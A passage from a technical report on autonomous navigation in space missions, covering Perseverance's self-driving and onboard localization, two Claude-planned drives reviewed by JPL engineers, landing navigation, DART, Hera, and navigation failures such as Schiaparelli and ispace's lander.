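| UNGUARDED | Follows the commanded path directly | 9,911 m | 23.4% | 82 m/h |
| GUARDED | Follows the commanded path but stops at an obstacle | 257 m | 0.6% | 91 m/h |
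| AVOID_KOZ | Avoids keep-out zones only | 0 m | 0% | – |

The remaining 0.7%, about 290 m, does not appear under any mode.

The same paper states that the rover has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, and most news reports repeat this figure. The table does not support it if "autonomously" means that the rover chose its own path. Elsewhere, JPL engineers have worded the claim more broadly, as using the navigation software to "execute or evaluate" a drive. The rover can analyse the terrain while it follows a path sent from Earth, and in UNGUARDED mode it does not act on the result. If the 90% includes such driving, then for about 14% of the total distance, or 6 km, the rover mapped the terrain but people chose the path.

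The rover could steer itself round obstacles over 75% of the distance. This is a great advance on the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity, for which Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* puts AutoNav's share at about 5%. Self-steering also no longer slows the rover down, because Perseverance has a second computer with a special processor for images. The rover is slower in UNGUARDED mode, probably because planners use that mode on harder ground.

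### The distance records of 2026

Perseverance has driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. On 11 October 2026 it broke Opportunity's record of 45.16 km, with 45.22 km on its odometer (NASA, 2026). It had been on Mars for five and a half years; Opportunity had taken almost 15. Perseverance had covered the marathon distance of 42.195 km on 14 June. According to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026), that took five years and four months, compared with 11 years and two months for Opportunity.

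These dates seem to clash with the table, whose distances already total 42 km by December 2025. Those are commanded distances, while IFLScience gives the odometer reading for the same day as 39.96 km. Slipping wheels may explain much of the difference, since they roll farther than the rover travels.

Perseverance set the record for the longest drive in a single sol on 19 June 2025, covering 411.7 m in about 4 hours 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). The rover steered itself for 403 m of that distance.

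Total distance also depends on how often scientists want to stop. Verma writes that two months before the rover broke the record, it was about 200 m short, which it could easily have covered in one drive, but the team stayed to study ancient outcrops. The mission has plenty of driving left. Engineers designed the rover for 20 km and have since tested its motors for a lifetime of 100 km. CBS News' *Perseverance Mars rover sets new driving record on surface of another world* reports that NASA has extended the mission to the end of 2028.

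### Two drives planned with Claude

In December 2025, JPL gave part of the human planners' job to Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic. Claude ran on Earth and placed the waypoints, and the rover's own software steered between them on Mars.

Claude received HiRISE images, slope data and information JPL had gathered over years of driving. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and drew a route between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised it and revised the waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

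JPL ran the commands through its digital twin, a software replica of the rover, and checked over 500,000 variables. Engineers also reviewed the route and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

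JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" and used the same images and data as they do. Anthropic's account contradicts this on both points, unless JPL means only the first draft. The correction also matters more than the word "minor" suggests, because AutoNav does not recognise sand. It would probably have steered the rover round a boulder, but a bad waypoint among the ripples could have led the rover into trouble. A simulation cannot replace the missing pictures, however many variables it tracks, because it can predict only the hazards in its terrain data.

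The drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a usable route with expert review. Two successes are too few to establish that its routes are as good as those of human planners, and AutoNav could have made up for some mistakes. A fairer test would compare the time taken and the corrections needed when Claude and the planners prepare the same drives separately.

Anthropic, which sells Claude, also reports that the engineers estimate that using it would halve the time needed for route planning, but gives no measured times. Faster planning would help the team because it has lost staff. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members left the robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, and that budget cuts allowed the project to replace only 40% of them.

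JPL and Anthropic do not appear to have announced any later drives of this kind. In October 2026, Verma wrote that the team was still exploring how generative AI could propose ways to steer AutoNav along a long route.

### Slipping on Summerland Trail

Perseverance began climbing Summerland Trail, a hillside on the way up the crater rim, on sol 1283, in late September 2024. (Maimone and colleagues give the year as 2025, but their sol numbers correspond to 2024.) The ground was much looser than expected, and drive after drive ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The climb had looked easy because the slope was 15 to 20 degrees at first and the surface resembled loose ground that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed before.

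Slip is the share of wheel movement that does not carry the rover forward:

slip = 1 − (distance travelled / distance the wheels rolled)

At 50% slip, the wheels roll 2 m for every metre gained, and at 94% they roll almost 17 m. A rover that keeps driving at high slip can dig itself in. Spirit never got out of the sand trap it drove into in 2009.

Perseverance's slip check stopped the rover as intended, but planners still had to find a way up the hill. They noticed rocks poking out on the northern side, where the ground might be firmer, and got the rover there by driving it across the slope and backwards, sometimes both at once. They also introduced slip tables, which let AutoNav keep driving with slip limits above 50%. The climb took until sol 1305. At Midtoya, another site on the rim, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of around 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock.

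AutoNav's height map could not have predicted any of this, because loose and firm ground can have the same shape. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) proposes learning the difference from the rover's own record. Its method finds the wheels' later path in pictures taken before the drive, and matches the look of the ground there to the response of the wheels and suspension. A network trained on these matches can then estimate from a new picture how easy the ground is to cross. The idea suits the problem, but the hardware test took place on Earth, mostly on flat ground with large rocks as obstacles, so it provides little evidence about slippery slopes. Experienced planners misjudged Summerland Trail because it looked like ground the rovers had crossed safely, and a network that judges ground by its appearance could make the same mistake.

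Settings can also stop a drive. After the climb, the steering motors repeatedly reported excessive current on easy ground. Engineers traced the fault to new settings they had introduced to prevent abrupt braking. These settings also made the control software stop monitoring the motors too soon, and a longer monitoring time solved the problem.

### Featureless ground and the 20-metre limit

Visual odometry needs visible features on the ground to track. Between 25 November and 3 December 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 m of ground with so few features that the software failed 34 times, which was 42% of all visual odometry failures up to sol 1710. Two drives in a row ended in faults, the second after 21 failures in 50 m.

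Visual odometry has succeeded 99.83% of the time over the whole mission, but failures were about 400 times as frequent in this stretch, with one every 2.2 m compared with about one every 900 m elsewhere. A rule that tolerates an occasional failure helps little when the cause lasts for dozens of metres.

For the third drive, on sol 1347, planners replaced the standard protection against repeated failures with a rule that visual odometry had to succeed at least once every 20 m. The failures continued for the first 26 m, until the rover reached ground with more features and the software worked normally again.

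The distance came from the rover's mechanical design specifications, which state that it can still free itself after its wheels have turned for 20 m without moving it forward. That would take about 13 minutes at the average self-steered speed. In theory, the limit covers the worst case. The planners also knew from the previous drives that the ground was firm and the rover was unlikely to sink.

Their decision was reasonable. Stopping is normally safe, but here it left the rover on the same bland ground with the same problem the next day. They had time to study the evidence, and they relaxed the protection for a particular drive instead of leaving the decision to the software.

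Two weaknesses remain. A design specification is not a flight test, and the successful drive did not test it either, because the rover never got stuck. The limit also protects only against digging in. If the wheels slipped by 10% for 20 m, the rover would be 2 m from where its software placed it, which could matter near a keep-out zone. (Since February 2026, the rover has been able to correct such errors against an orbital map, but only at the end of a drive.)

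A shorter limit might have worked too. The mission's success rate implies a little over one measurement per metre, so roughly 60% of the attempts on the bland stretch must have succeeded. With a limit of 10 m, the rover would probably still have crossed that stretch, and its wheels could have spun for only half as long before it stopped.

### CADRE and cooperating rovers

Perseverance plans its path without having to account for other moving vehicles. NASA's CADRE (Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration) is meant to show that a group of suitcase-sized, solar-powered rovers can gather data together on the Moon without direct commands from Earth. They will use cameras and ground-penetrating radar to map the surface and subsurface. An early version of their software came from A-PUFFER, a JPL project with shoebox-sized rovers that fold nearly flat.

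Signals reach the Moon quickly enough for remote control, so the better reasons for autonomy here are the short schedule and the workload for operators. According to JPL, the experiments have to fit into the daylight hours of a single lunar day, about 14 Earth days, and people would find it hard to steer several rovers at once while coordinating their measurements.

Cooperating rovers can also get in each other's way. Two rovers could choose the same gap between rocks, much as two satellites can dodge into each other's path. Slow rovers can at least stop, but if each waits for the other to go first, neither moves. An hour lost this way matters more in a two-week mission than in one that lasts years.

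CADRE has no results from the Moon yet. JPL has prepared the rovers for transport to Intuitive Machines in Houston, whose IM-3 lander is to carry them to Reiner Gamma, a region on the western edge of the Moon's near side. NASA expected a launch by early 2026, but Zacks Equity Research reported that the lander's target is now March or April 2027.

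## Locating a rover without help from Earth

Perseverance measures its movement by visual odometry, but planners draw its waypoints and keep-out zones on an orbital map. To stay clear of those zones, the rover needs to know its position on that map. Mars has no satellite navigation, so since 2004 specialists on Earth have worked out this position for NASA's Mars rovers. After a drive, the rover sends home a panorama, the specialists match it to orbital images, and the team sends the position back with the next commands. This can take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). The wait mattered little for earlier rovers, which typically covered only tens of metres a sol when they steered themselves. Perseverance can cover several hundred, and since February 2026 it has been able to match the images itself with a system called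 Mars Global Localization.

### How position error ends a drive

Each visual odometry measurement has a small error, and the errors add up because each new position is calculated from the previous one. The software therefore also tracks its uncertainty, the radius of a circle around the estimated position that should contain the rover. In *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*, Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024) show this radius growing over a 655.8 m drive from zero to 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance.

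To keep the rover safe, the software widens every keep-out zone by the current uncertainty in the rover's position. Suppose two sand fields lie 40 m apart and the uncertainty grows by 5 m for every 100 m driven. After 200 m, each zone has grown by 10 m and the gap between them has shrunk to 20 m. After 400 m, the gap has closed, so the software finds no permitted route and ends the drive, even if its estimate of the rover's position is exactly right. This cut short a long drive by Perseverance through a narrow corridor on sol 385. By mid-February 2026, the rover's longest drive without human review was 699.9 m, spread over three sols.

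### Matching rover pictures to an orbital map

Nash, Dwight and colleagues (2024), in *Censible*, describe the matching method, which has five steps:

1. Orientation. The rover finds the Sun to work out which way it is facing, so that the search only has to determine its position.
2. Panorama. It takes five stereo pairs of pictures that together cover a full circle.
3. Overhead mosaic. Software evens out the brightness, calculates distances from each pair and redraws the ground as seen from above, in squares of 25 cm. It uses only ground between 3 and 40 m away. It also makes a height map.
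4. Matching. The software slides the mosaic across the orbital map around the estimated position. A search of 30 m in each direction covers 240 × 240 = 57,600 possible positions.
5. Correction. A curved surface fitted to the scores around the best match gives a position finer than one square. The difference from the old estimate is the correction.

The software compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and records only which is brighter. Brightness alone is a poor guide because the orbiter photographed the ground under different light. If a pixel and its neighbour have values of 100 and 120 in the mosaic and 40 and 55 on the map, the two comparisons agree. The software judges each position mainly by how few comparisons disagree and, to a lesser extent, by how closely the heights match. It ignores ground hidden behind rocks. The method uses no machine learning. Other researchers have proposed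 neural networks for this task, but large networks are hard to upload to Mars and to fit in a rover's memory.

### Accuracy at 264 past stops

Nash and colleagues tested the method on all 264 panoramas available from the mission's first two and a half years. They compared its results with positions that specialists had found by hand.

| Method | Average error | 99% of errors within | Errors over 5 m |
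|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour comparison, standard settings | 0.36 m | 0.93 m | 0 |
| The same, with a 50 cm map | 0.48 m | 1.02 m | 0 |
| The same, with one stereo pair | 0.88 m | 20.09 m | 6 |
| The same, searching up to 150 m away | 0.92 m | 0.95 m | 1 |
| Normalised cross-correlation, which compares brightness patterns | 24.97 m | 45.90 m | 225 |

The largest error at standard settings was 1.07 m. These figures measure agreement with the specialists' positions, which are themselves accurate only to about half a metre. JPL's accuracy figure of about 25 cm is the most common error, and the average is higher.

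Finding no large error in 264 attempts is strong evidence that the method is reliable, although a true rate of about one in 90 could still produce that result. The researchers also used the same panoramas to decide which processing steps to keep, so new terrain could be harder. In the wider search, a single bad match, wrong by about 150 m, raised the average error from 0.36 to 0.92 m. A larger search area is more likely to contain another place that looks similar.

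### A phone processor on Mars

The matching would take hours on the rover's main computers, so JPL runs it on a Snapdragon 801, a commercial processor found in many phones of the mid-2010s, which takes about two minutes. The chip is in the base station that Perseverance used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. Maimone and colleagues say it is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers, while JPL says more than 100 times.

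The speed comes with much less protection from radiation. Nash, Verma and colleagues, in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, compare the two processors:

| | RAD750 (main computer) | Snapdragon 801 (base station) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 133 MHz | Four cores at 2,360 MHz |
| Memory | 128 MB, with error correction | 1.55 GB, without error correction |
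| Simulated errors per bit per second | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Simulated errors per day | 13, corrected | 4,313, uncorrected |

Lupu and colleagues give higher figures for the main computer, but the phone chip is far faster on either set.

Per bit, the simulated error rate of the commercial chip is about 3,200 times higher. The daily totals are less reliable. At the stated rate per bit, 1.55 GB of memory would have well over 250,000 errors a day, and 4,313 would correspond to only 25 MB. The simulation also assumed radiation similar to a severe environment in geostationary orbit, not on the surface of Mars. Even 4,313 errors a day would mean about six during a two-minute run. Yet pairs of runs on Mars have given identical results, so either the true rate is much lower or most of the errors do no harm.

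### The checks on each result

JPL therefore leaves critical, real-time work to the main computer and gives the base station only the image matching. The pictures take about 30 minutes to cross the slow cable between them, but the rover can do other work in the meantime. Its software accepts a new position only after these checks:

| Check | How it works | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Software calculates a short number from each file and compares it with the expected one | Damage to the program, map, pictures or results |
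| Repeated runs | The base station calculates the position at least twice | A passing error that affects one run |
| Restart | The base station restarts between runs, which clears its memory | An error left over from the previous run |
| Time limit | A run that takes more than three minutes fails | A flipped bit that makes the program hang |
| Comparison | The main computer compares the results | Runs that disagree |
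| Starting position | The main computer checks which position estimate the search started from | A search around the wrong place |
| Maximum correction | The main computer rejects a shift above a set limit | A match with similar ground far away |
| Confidence limits | Two measures of match quality must pass a threshold | An ambiguous match, for example on featureless ground |

The hardened computer makes the final comparison, so a fault in the commercial chip cannot approve its own result.

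### From an isolated trial to shadow mode

A wrong position could send a rover worth billions of dollars into a hazard, so JPL gave the system authority in stages. Engineers first used a sandbox, an isolated environment on the base station, to show that the new software could run there safely. In September 2023, the system processed pictures from an earlier Martian day and sent the resulting position to Earth, but the rover did not use it. The program took up only 744 kilobytes, and a map of 200 by 200 m took another 250 kilobytes.

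To connect the base station to the rover's driving software, JPL had to change the software at both ends of the radio link. Updating the ground system's list of commands and testing it took nine months. On 16 December 2024, the team ran the complete process in shadow mode, with fresh pictures but no change to the rover's position. It failed almost immediately because the first picture's checksum did not match after the transfer.

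Engineers then transferred the same files on the rover's twin on Earth without a problem, which suggested a random bit flip. They repeated the test on Mars on 24 January 2025, and every file arrived intact. This supported that explanation without proving it.

The January test produced two accurate positions that differed by 1 mm. That difference does not matter for driving, but the rules required identical results, so the system rejected both. The team at first suspected another random bit flip. When it repeated the test, small differences appeared across six runs, too often for random flips, which are rare, so the memory itself seemed to be damaged.

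### Finding and isolating weak bits

The base station's memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, with a charge for 1 and none for 0. The charge leaks, so the memory usually rewrites every bit about 16 times a second. Radiation gradually makes the capacitors leak faster, until some lose their charge between rewrites and a 1 turns into a 0. A restart clears an ordinary bit flip but cannot repair these weak bits, because their capacitors still leak too fast.

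Nash and colleagues tested for weak bits by writing patterns into about 1 GB of memory and reading them back after 0, 5 and 30 seconds. On 18 June 2025, the test without a delay found two bad addresses, and the 5- and 30-second tests found 14 each. Those two tests had 13 addresses in common, so the total was 15. Every faulty bit read 0, as expected from a leaking capacitor. Tests found 20 weak bits in early July and 27 on 6 July, when the test followed a localization run. The discovery also explained puzzling errors in the base station during the helicopter's mission.

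JPL reports about 25 damaged bits in 1 GB, close to the 27 found in the last of these tests, while Maimone and colleagues count at least 46 in 2 GB. The two figures are compatible because a single test covers only part of the memory and catches only the bits that fail while it runs. The larger figure may combine different addresses from several tests, although the paper does not explain how the bits were counted. Even 46 weak bits would be only about one in 350 million.

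JPL's remedy is a program that finds the memory pages with known weak bits and holds them so that the localization software cannot use them. A page is a small block of memory, usually 4 kilobytes, so the loss is tiny. In the first flight trial, on 25 August 2025, one of three runs succeeded. It quarantined 29 pages, and three memory tests afterwards found no errors. In the other two runs, the rover's software marked the base station as "sick", a status that blocks further use until a command from Earth clears it. The team reduced the program's memory request and simplified its search, and the next three runs succeeded.

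Maimone and colleagues found that weak bits flipped more often at higher temperatures, although the June test had revealed some weak bits below 60 °C. The base station also stops processing at 90 °C, so the team switched on a function that slows the chip before it gets that hot. Two tests in November 2025 showed no memory corruption.

### From exact agreement to a 10 cm tolerance

The quarantine list covered only the weak bits engineers had already found, and new ones kept appearing. Most of the memory holds pictures and maps, so a faulty bit typically changes the brightness of one pixel and moves the calculated position by less than 1 cm. If the software had continued to require identical results, it would have rejected good positions over these harmless differences.

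The new rule accepts two results if they differ by no more than 10 cm in horizontal position, in three-dimensional position, and in uncertainty. Since the method's average error was 36 cm in the tests, this tolerance reduces accuracy only slightly. A full update of the main computer's software can take months or years, so engineers loaded the comparison into its working memory as a temporary patch.

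Agreement within 10 cm is still good protection against random errors. Suppose such errors ruin one run in ten, and a ruined run puts the rover anywhere in the search area of 60 by 60 m. Both runs would fail once in 100 pairs. The second wrong position would then fall within 10 cm of the first with a probability of:

π × 0.1² / 60² ≈ 1 in 115,000

A false agreement would therefore occur about once in 11 million pairs.

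The calculation assumes that the two runs fail independently. If the orbital map is out of place, the rover's measured orientation is wrong, or the program contains an error, both runs will make the same mistake and agree. A weak bit outside the quarantine could also affect both runs if the program received the same piece of memory each time. More repetitions would not reveal such an error, but the maximum correction limits how far it can move the estimated position.

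Because the old rule required exact agreement, a 1 mm difference in January 2025 led the team to look for damaged memory. The new tolerance would have accepted that difference, and the team might not have looked. It makes sense for the rover to accept small differences while engineers continue to record them.

### Use since February 2026

On 2 February 2026, Perseverance updated its position this way for the first time, after driving itself 159 m. The first run failed because a picture's checksum did not match, but the next two gave identical results. The correction was 1.27 m, and the uncertainty fell from 8.4 to 1.5 m. Without the update, the software would have widened the keep-out zones far more than necessary, because the old uncertainty was more than six times the correction. JPL's *Perseverance Pinpoints Its Location at ‘Mala Mala’* (2026) describes the area as relatively featureless,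 which made the first attempt harder.

On 16 February, after a 36 m drive directed by people, two runs again gave identical results, and the rover accepted a correction of 35 cm. The correction was about as large as the method's average error, so the new position was not necessarily more accurate than the old one. Neither success tested the 10 cm tolerance, because the results would also have passed the original rule.

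JPL calls these the first uses in regular operations, but Nash and colleagues describe the run on 2 February as a demonstration and say the team was still building the system into its daily planning. In October 2026, Verma presented it as a working capability for the end of a drive. Maimone, quoted by Universe Today, said the newest software lets the rover check its position "mid-drive". Both may be right, because the end of one sol's driving can fall in the middle of a plan that covers several sols. Neither account covers how often the rover has used the system since February or how many results it has rejected.

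JPL also says that the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but it needs a map of the ground ahead. The map uploaded in December 2025 covered about 1 square km at a resolution of 50 cm. At its record pace, Perseverance could cross that area in less than three sols. People must also mark the sand on any new map.

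## Landing, flying and approaching small bodies

A lander falling towards Mars, a helicopter in flight or a probe closing on an asteroid cannot stop and wait for help from Earth, as a rover can. Its software has to act on its own estimate of the craft's position and speed. In the four accidents compared below, that estimate was wrong.

### How Perseverance landed

Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021. Cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could not escape covered a large part of the site, according to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*. Earlier missions had considered the crater too dangerous, the PDS Ring-Moon Systems Node notes. The landing involved five tasks:

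1. Inertial navigation. Software adds up the readings of gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, to track position, velocity and attitude from a known starting point. If the starting velocity is wrong by 1 m per second, the position is wrong by 420 m after a seven-minute descent.
2. Altitude measurement. Once the heat shield has dropped away, a radar measures the distance to the ground along its beam. Software multiplies this by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical, so 4,000 m at 20 degrees gives an altitude of about 3,760 m. A wrong attitude therefore produces a wrong altitude.
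3. Map matching. A camera photographs the ground, and software matches landmarks in the pictures to a map made from orbital images. Combined with the inertial data, the matches give the lander's position on the map.
4. Choice of a safe site. A second map marks the hazards. Software calculates where the lander is heading and, if that spot is dangerous, picks the safest one within reach.
5. Engine control. Software plans a path to the chosen spot and adjusts the thrust to follow it. Way, Brugarolas and colleagues (2021) describe six feedback loops that controlled eight engines.

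The lander used the pictures to work out its position. The camera had a 90-degree view and recorded 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Looking straight down from 4 km, it would cover a square 8 km wide at almost 8 m per pixel. That is far too coarse to show most of the rocks that could damage a rover, so the hazards had to be on the map already.

*Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* states that the lander had to touch down within 60 m of the chosen target. The 60 m covered errors in selecting the target, estimating the lander's position and steering. If the three errors were independent and equally large, each could be about 35 m.

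JPL (2021) says the lander could still land without map matching, and that the simple connection between map matching and the older landing system "does no harm" to the older system. This is a sound way to add a function, because the lander loses only the chance to avoid hazards if a match fails. However, it does not protect against a wrong match that looks right, which could steer the lander into a dune field. One successful landing is not enough to estimate how rare such matches are. NASA's earlier helicopter test and thousands of simulated landings provide broader evidence.

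Map matching has made recent Moon landings more precise, but landers still need reliable altitude readings and working engines. In January 2024, Japan's SLIM matched craters to a map and came down about 55 m from its target, but it lost thrust from one of its engines and ended up on its nose. Blue Ghost, from the US company Firefly Aerospace, landed upright in March 2025. Four days later, Intuitive Machines' Athena fell on its side after trouble with its laser altimeter.

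### Steering towards an asteroid by images

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) deliberately struck Dimorphos, the 150 m moon of the asteroid Didymos, on 26 September 2022. It hit at more than 22,000 km per hour and shortened the moon's orbit by 33 minutes, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports. The spacecraft steered itself for about the last four hours by repeating three steps:

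1. It took a picture, found the bright patches in it and selected the target.
2. It checked whether the target was drifting against the stars. A target that grows without drifting is straight ahead on a collision course.
3. If the target drifted, it fired thrusters sideways until the drift stopped.

DART approached at 6.1 km per second, so it was 22,000 km away an hour before impact. From there, Dimorphos looked as small as a coin seen from more than 3 km away. The camera could not distinguish Dimorphos from the much larger Didymos until about then, so the software aimed at Didymos first and switched later. Ten minutes before impact, a sideways speed error of 1 m per second would have made DART miss by 600 m, four times the width of Dimorphos.

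Didymos was about 11 million km from Earth, so sending a picture to Earth and a reply back would have taken 73 seconds of travel time. People could have sent the early corrections, but they could hardly have analysed the pictures and replied in time for the last ones.

A spacecraft can hit an asteroid using its direction without the exact distance, but it needs both to stay near one. ESA's Hera, which is studying the results of the impact, can get both from a picture of Didymos. According to ESA's *Hera spacecraft self driving navigation test* (2019), the software fits a circle around the roughly round asteroid. The circle's centre gives the direction and its size gives the distance. Didymos is about 780 m wide, so if it spans 1.8 degrees, it is about 25 km away. ESA's *Virtual flying lessons for Hera asteroid mission* adds that the software can also use a laser altimeter and inertial sensors.

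### What Hera's software may do

Hera reached the asteroids in November 2026. According to Red Uno's *Estudiarán el asteroide cuya órbita fue desviada por la NASA* (2026), it had begun braking on 2 October, reducing its speed relative to them from 285 to 1 m per second, and its first manoeuvre near them was due on 4 November. ESA presented the first close-up results on 25 November.

People were probably still directing Hera's navigation then. Palomino (2023), from the group that built the navigation system, describes manual operation during the cruise and the first part of the work near the asteroids. The software would then gain authority step by step as it passes tests in flight. ESA plans to use autonomous navigation once Hera has released its two small satellites, Juventas and Milani. Red Uno reports that the releases are due on 6 and 30 January 2027. No public flight report appears to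 confirm how much authority the software has had since arrival.

ESA's accounts differ on whether Hera needs this autonomy. In ESA's *Self-driving spacecraft set for planetary defence expedition*, the lead systems engineer says people can operate the whole mission from the ground and will test the self-driving system after the main goals are met, when they can take more risk. But ESA (2025) says Hera will need the system to navigate safely.

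*Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки последствия* (2026) reports that Hera is flying 25 to 30 km from a pair of asteroids at about 12 cm per second. At that speed, it would take more than two days to cover 25 km, which leaves people plenty of time to correct its path. The article also reports hundreds of unexpected boulders, each several metres wide, orbiting the pair. The team will have to allow for them in closer approaches.

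Keeping the asteroid in view is harder at close range. If Hera is 100 m to one side of its predicted position, an asteroid 25 km away appears only 0.2 degrees from where the camera is pointing. At 1 km, the error is 5.7 degrees, enough to put the asteroid's centre outside the camera's field of view, which is about 5.5 degrees wide. Commands based on hours-old positions could leave Hera photographing empty space, but onboard software could turn the camera back towards the asteroid.

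### Four accidents compared

| Spacecraft | Bad measurement or assumption | What the software calculated | Action | Check that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART, 2005 | A satellite-navigation receiver gave the wrong velocity | The target was 130 m away and the gap was growing | It flew into the target | A separate distance measurement for collision avoidance |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | A rotation sensor signalled an overload for too long | The lander was almost upside down and below ground | It dropped its parachute and stopped its engines too early | Rejecting impossible altitudes and using a backup landing mode |
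| ispace's first lander, 2023 | The altitude would not change as suddenly as it did | The altimeter had failed | It descended slowly until its fuel ran out | Simulating the terrain on the actual route |
| Ingenuity, 2024 | The ground would have enough visible features | A wrong horizontal speed | It landed while moving sideways | Checking the terrain before take-off |

### DART's namesake of 2005

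The earlier DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was supposed to approach the satellite MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how it instead hit the satellite less than 11 hours after its launch on 15 April 2005.

DART's software estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimates and started again from the main GPS receiver, whose velocity readings were wrong by about 0.6 m per second. The new estimates also drifted away from the measurements, so the software reset itself about every three minutes, long enough for an uncorrected error of that size to add up to 108 m. DART wasted fuel correcting for movements that had not happened.

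A laser-based sensor was to take over for the final approach, but it would measure the distance to MUBLCOM only after DART had passed through an imaginary sphere 200 m behind the satellite. The sphere had a radius of 6.3 m, and DART missed it by less than 2 m. The sensor therefore kept supplying only the direction to the satellite, which helped DART line up with it but not keep away from it.

DART was approaching MUBLCOM at 1.5 m per second when they collided, but its software calculated that it was moving away at 0.3 m per second. Its collision-avoidance function had activated 83 seconds earlier but used the same faulty position and speed estimates. Hitomi's fault protection later had the same weakness. MUBLCOM survived without significant damage and returned to service.

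The receiver's error was a known bug, but the team had never installed the fix. Simulations before the flight assumed perfect velocity measurements. Engineers had also changed the relative weighting of estimates and measurements late in development without properly testing the change. Investigators found that the original weighting would have ended the cycle of resets.

Operators noticed the navigation problem hours before the collision, but DART had no way to receive commands. Its designers had left this out because they thought doing so was more consistent with a demonstration of autonomy. Operators could not have steered DART through its last seconds, but they might have had time to call off the approach. The case is a strong argument against flying AstroForge's Autonomy-1 without a receiver.

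### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The official inquiry, summarised in *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), traced the crash to a brief swing under the parachute. The lander turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure, so the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second.

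Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer, and the estimated attitude ended up wrong by about 165 degrees. If the maximum rate was around 150 degrees per second, an error that large takes 1.1 seconds to build up, and 15 milliseconds would have produced only about 2 degrees.

Schiaparelli's radar worked correctly, but the software used the wrong angle, 165 degrees, to convert the radar's distances into altitudes. The cosine of that angle is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km became an altitude of about −3.6 km. The software released the parachute, and the engines fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at around 540 km per hour.

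A check had detected that the radar and inertial data disagreed. After five seconds, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. That rule made sense, but it did not test the attitude estimate. The inquiry recommended adding simple checks, since an altitude can't be negative or fall from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The radar echoes from the ground were also evidence that the lander was not upside down.

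Besides rejecting the impossible altitude, Schiaparelli would have needed another way to land, which the inquiry thought the lander's radar could have provided. *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* (Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues, 2022) describes a central radar beam surrounded by three others, each angled 20 degrees from it. If the lander hangs straight at 1,000 m above level ground, the three outer beams each measure 1,064 m. If it leans 5 degrees in the direction of one beam, that beam measures 1,103 m and the other two 1,052 m. The lander's tilt can be calculated from these differences without the rotation sensor, but the direction it faces around the vertical cannot.

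Tolker-Nielsen notes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and nobody would then have found the other weaknesses. A successful landing is therefore limited evidence that the software can handle faults.

### ispace's first lunar lander

On 26 April 2023, the first lander of the Japanese company ispace slowed to its planned touchdown speed of less than 1 m per second while still about 5 km above the Moon. ispace (2023) found that the measured altitude had jumped when the lander crossed a cliff about 3 km high on a crater rim. The software classified the altimeter as faulty and stopped using it. Moon Monday confirms that the altimeter, a laser rangefinder, had measured the drop correctly.

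The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out. A fall from 5 km in lunar gravity takes about 79 seconds and ends at almost 130 m per second. The cliff explains about 3 km of the 5 km error. Once the software stopped using the altimeter, errors in the inertial estimate could also grow uncorrected, which may account for part of the remaining 2 km.

ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It ran many simulations, but they did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The filter was there to protect the lander from a broken altimeter. In Schiaparelli's case, the software relied on an inertial estimate that was wrong, and in ispace's case it rejected a sensor that was right. A fixed rule about which source to believe can fail either way.

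The company modified the software for its second lander and chose the approach more carefully, according to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. That lander crashed in June 2025, and the company blamed a rangefinder that delivered valid readings too late. The crash therefore does not show that the correction to the filter was wrong.

### When a filter rejects a correct altitude

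Suppose a lander descends at 60 m per second until it calculates an altitude of 1,500 m, then brakes at 1.2 m per second squared to stop at the ground. Its software rejects any altimeter reading that differs from the expected altitude by more than 500 m. At 6,000 m, the lander passes over a cliff, where the ground drops by 3,000 m.

| Time after the cliff | Expected altitude | Correct reading | Difference | Result |
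|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5,940 m | 8,940 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |
| 2 s | 5,880 m | 8,880 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |
| 125 s | 0 m | 3,000 m | 3,000 m | Rejected |

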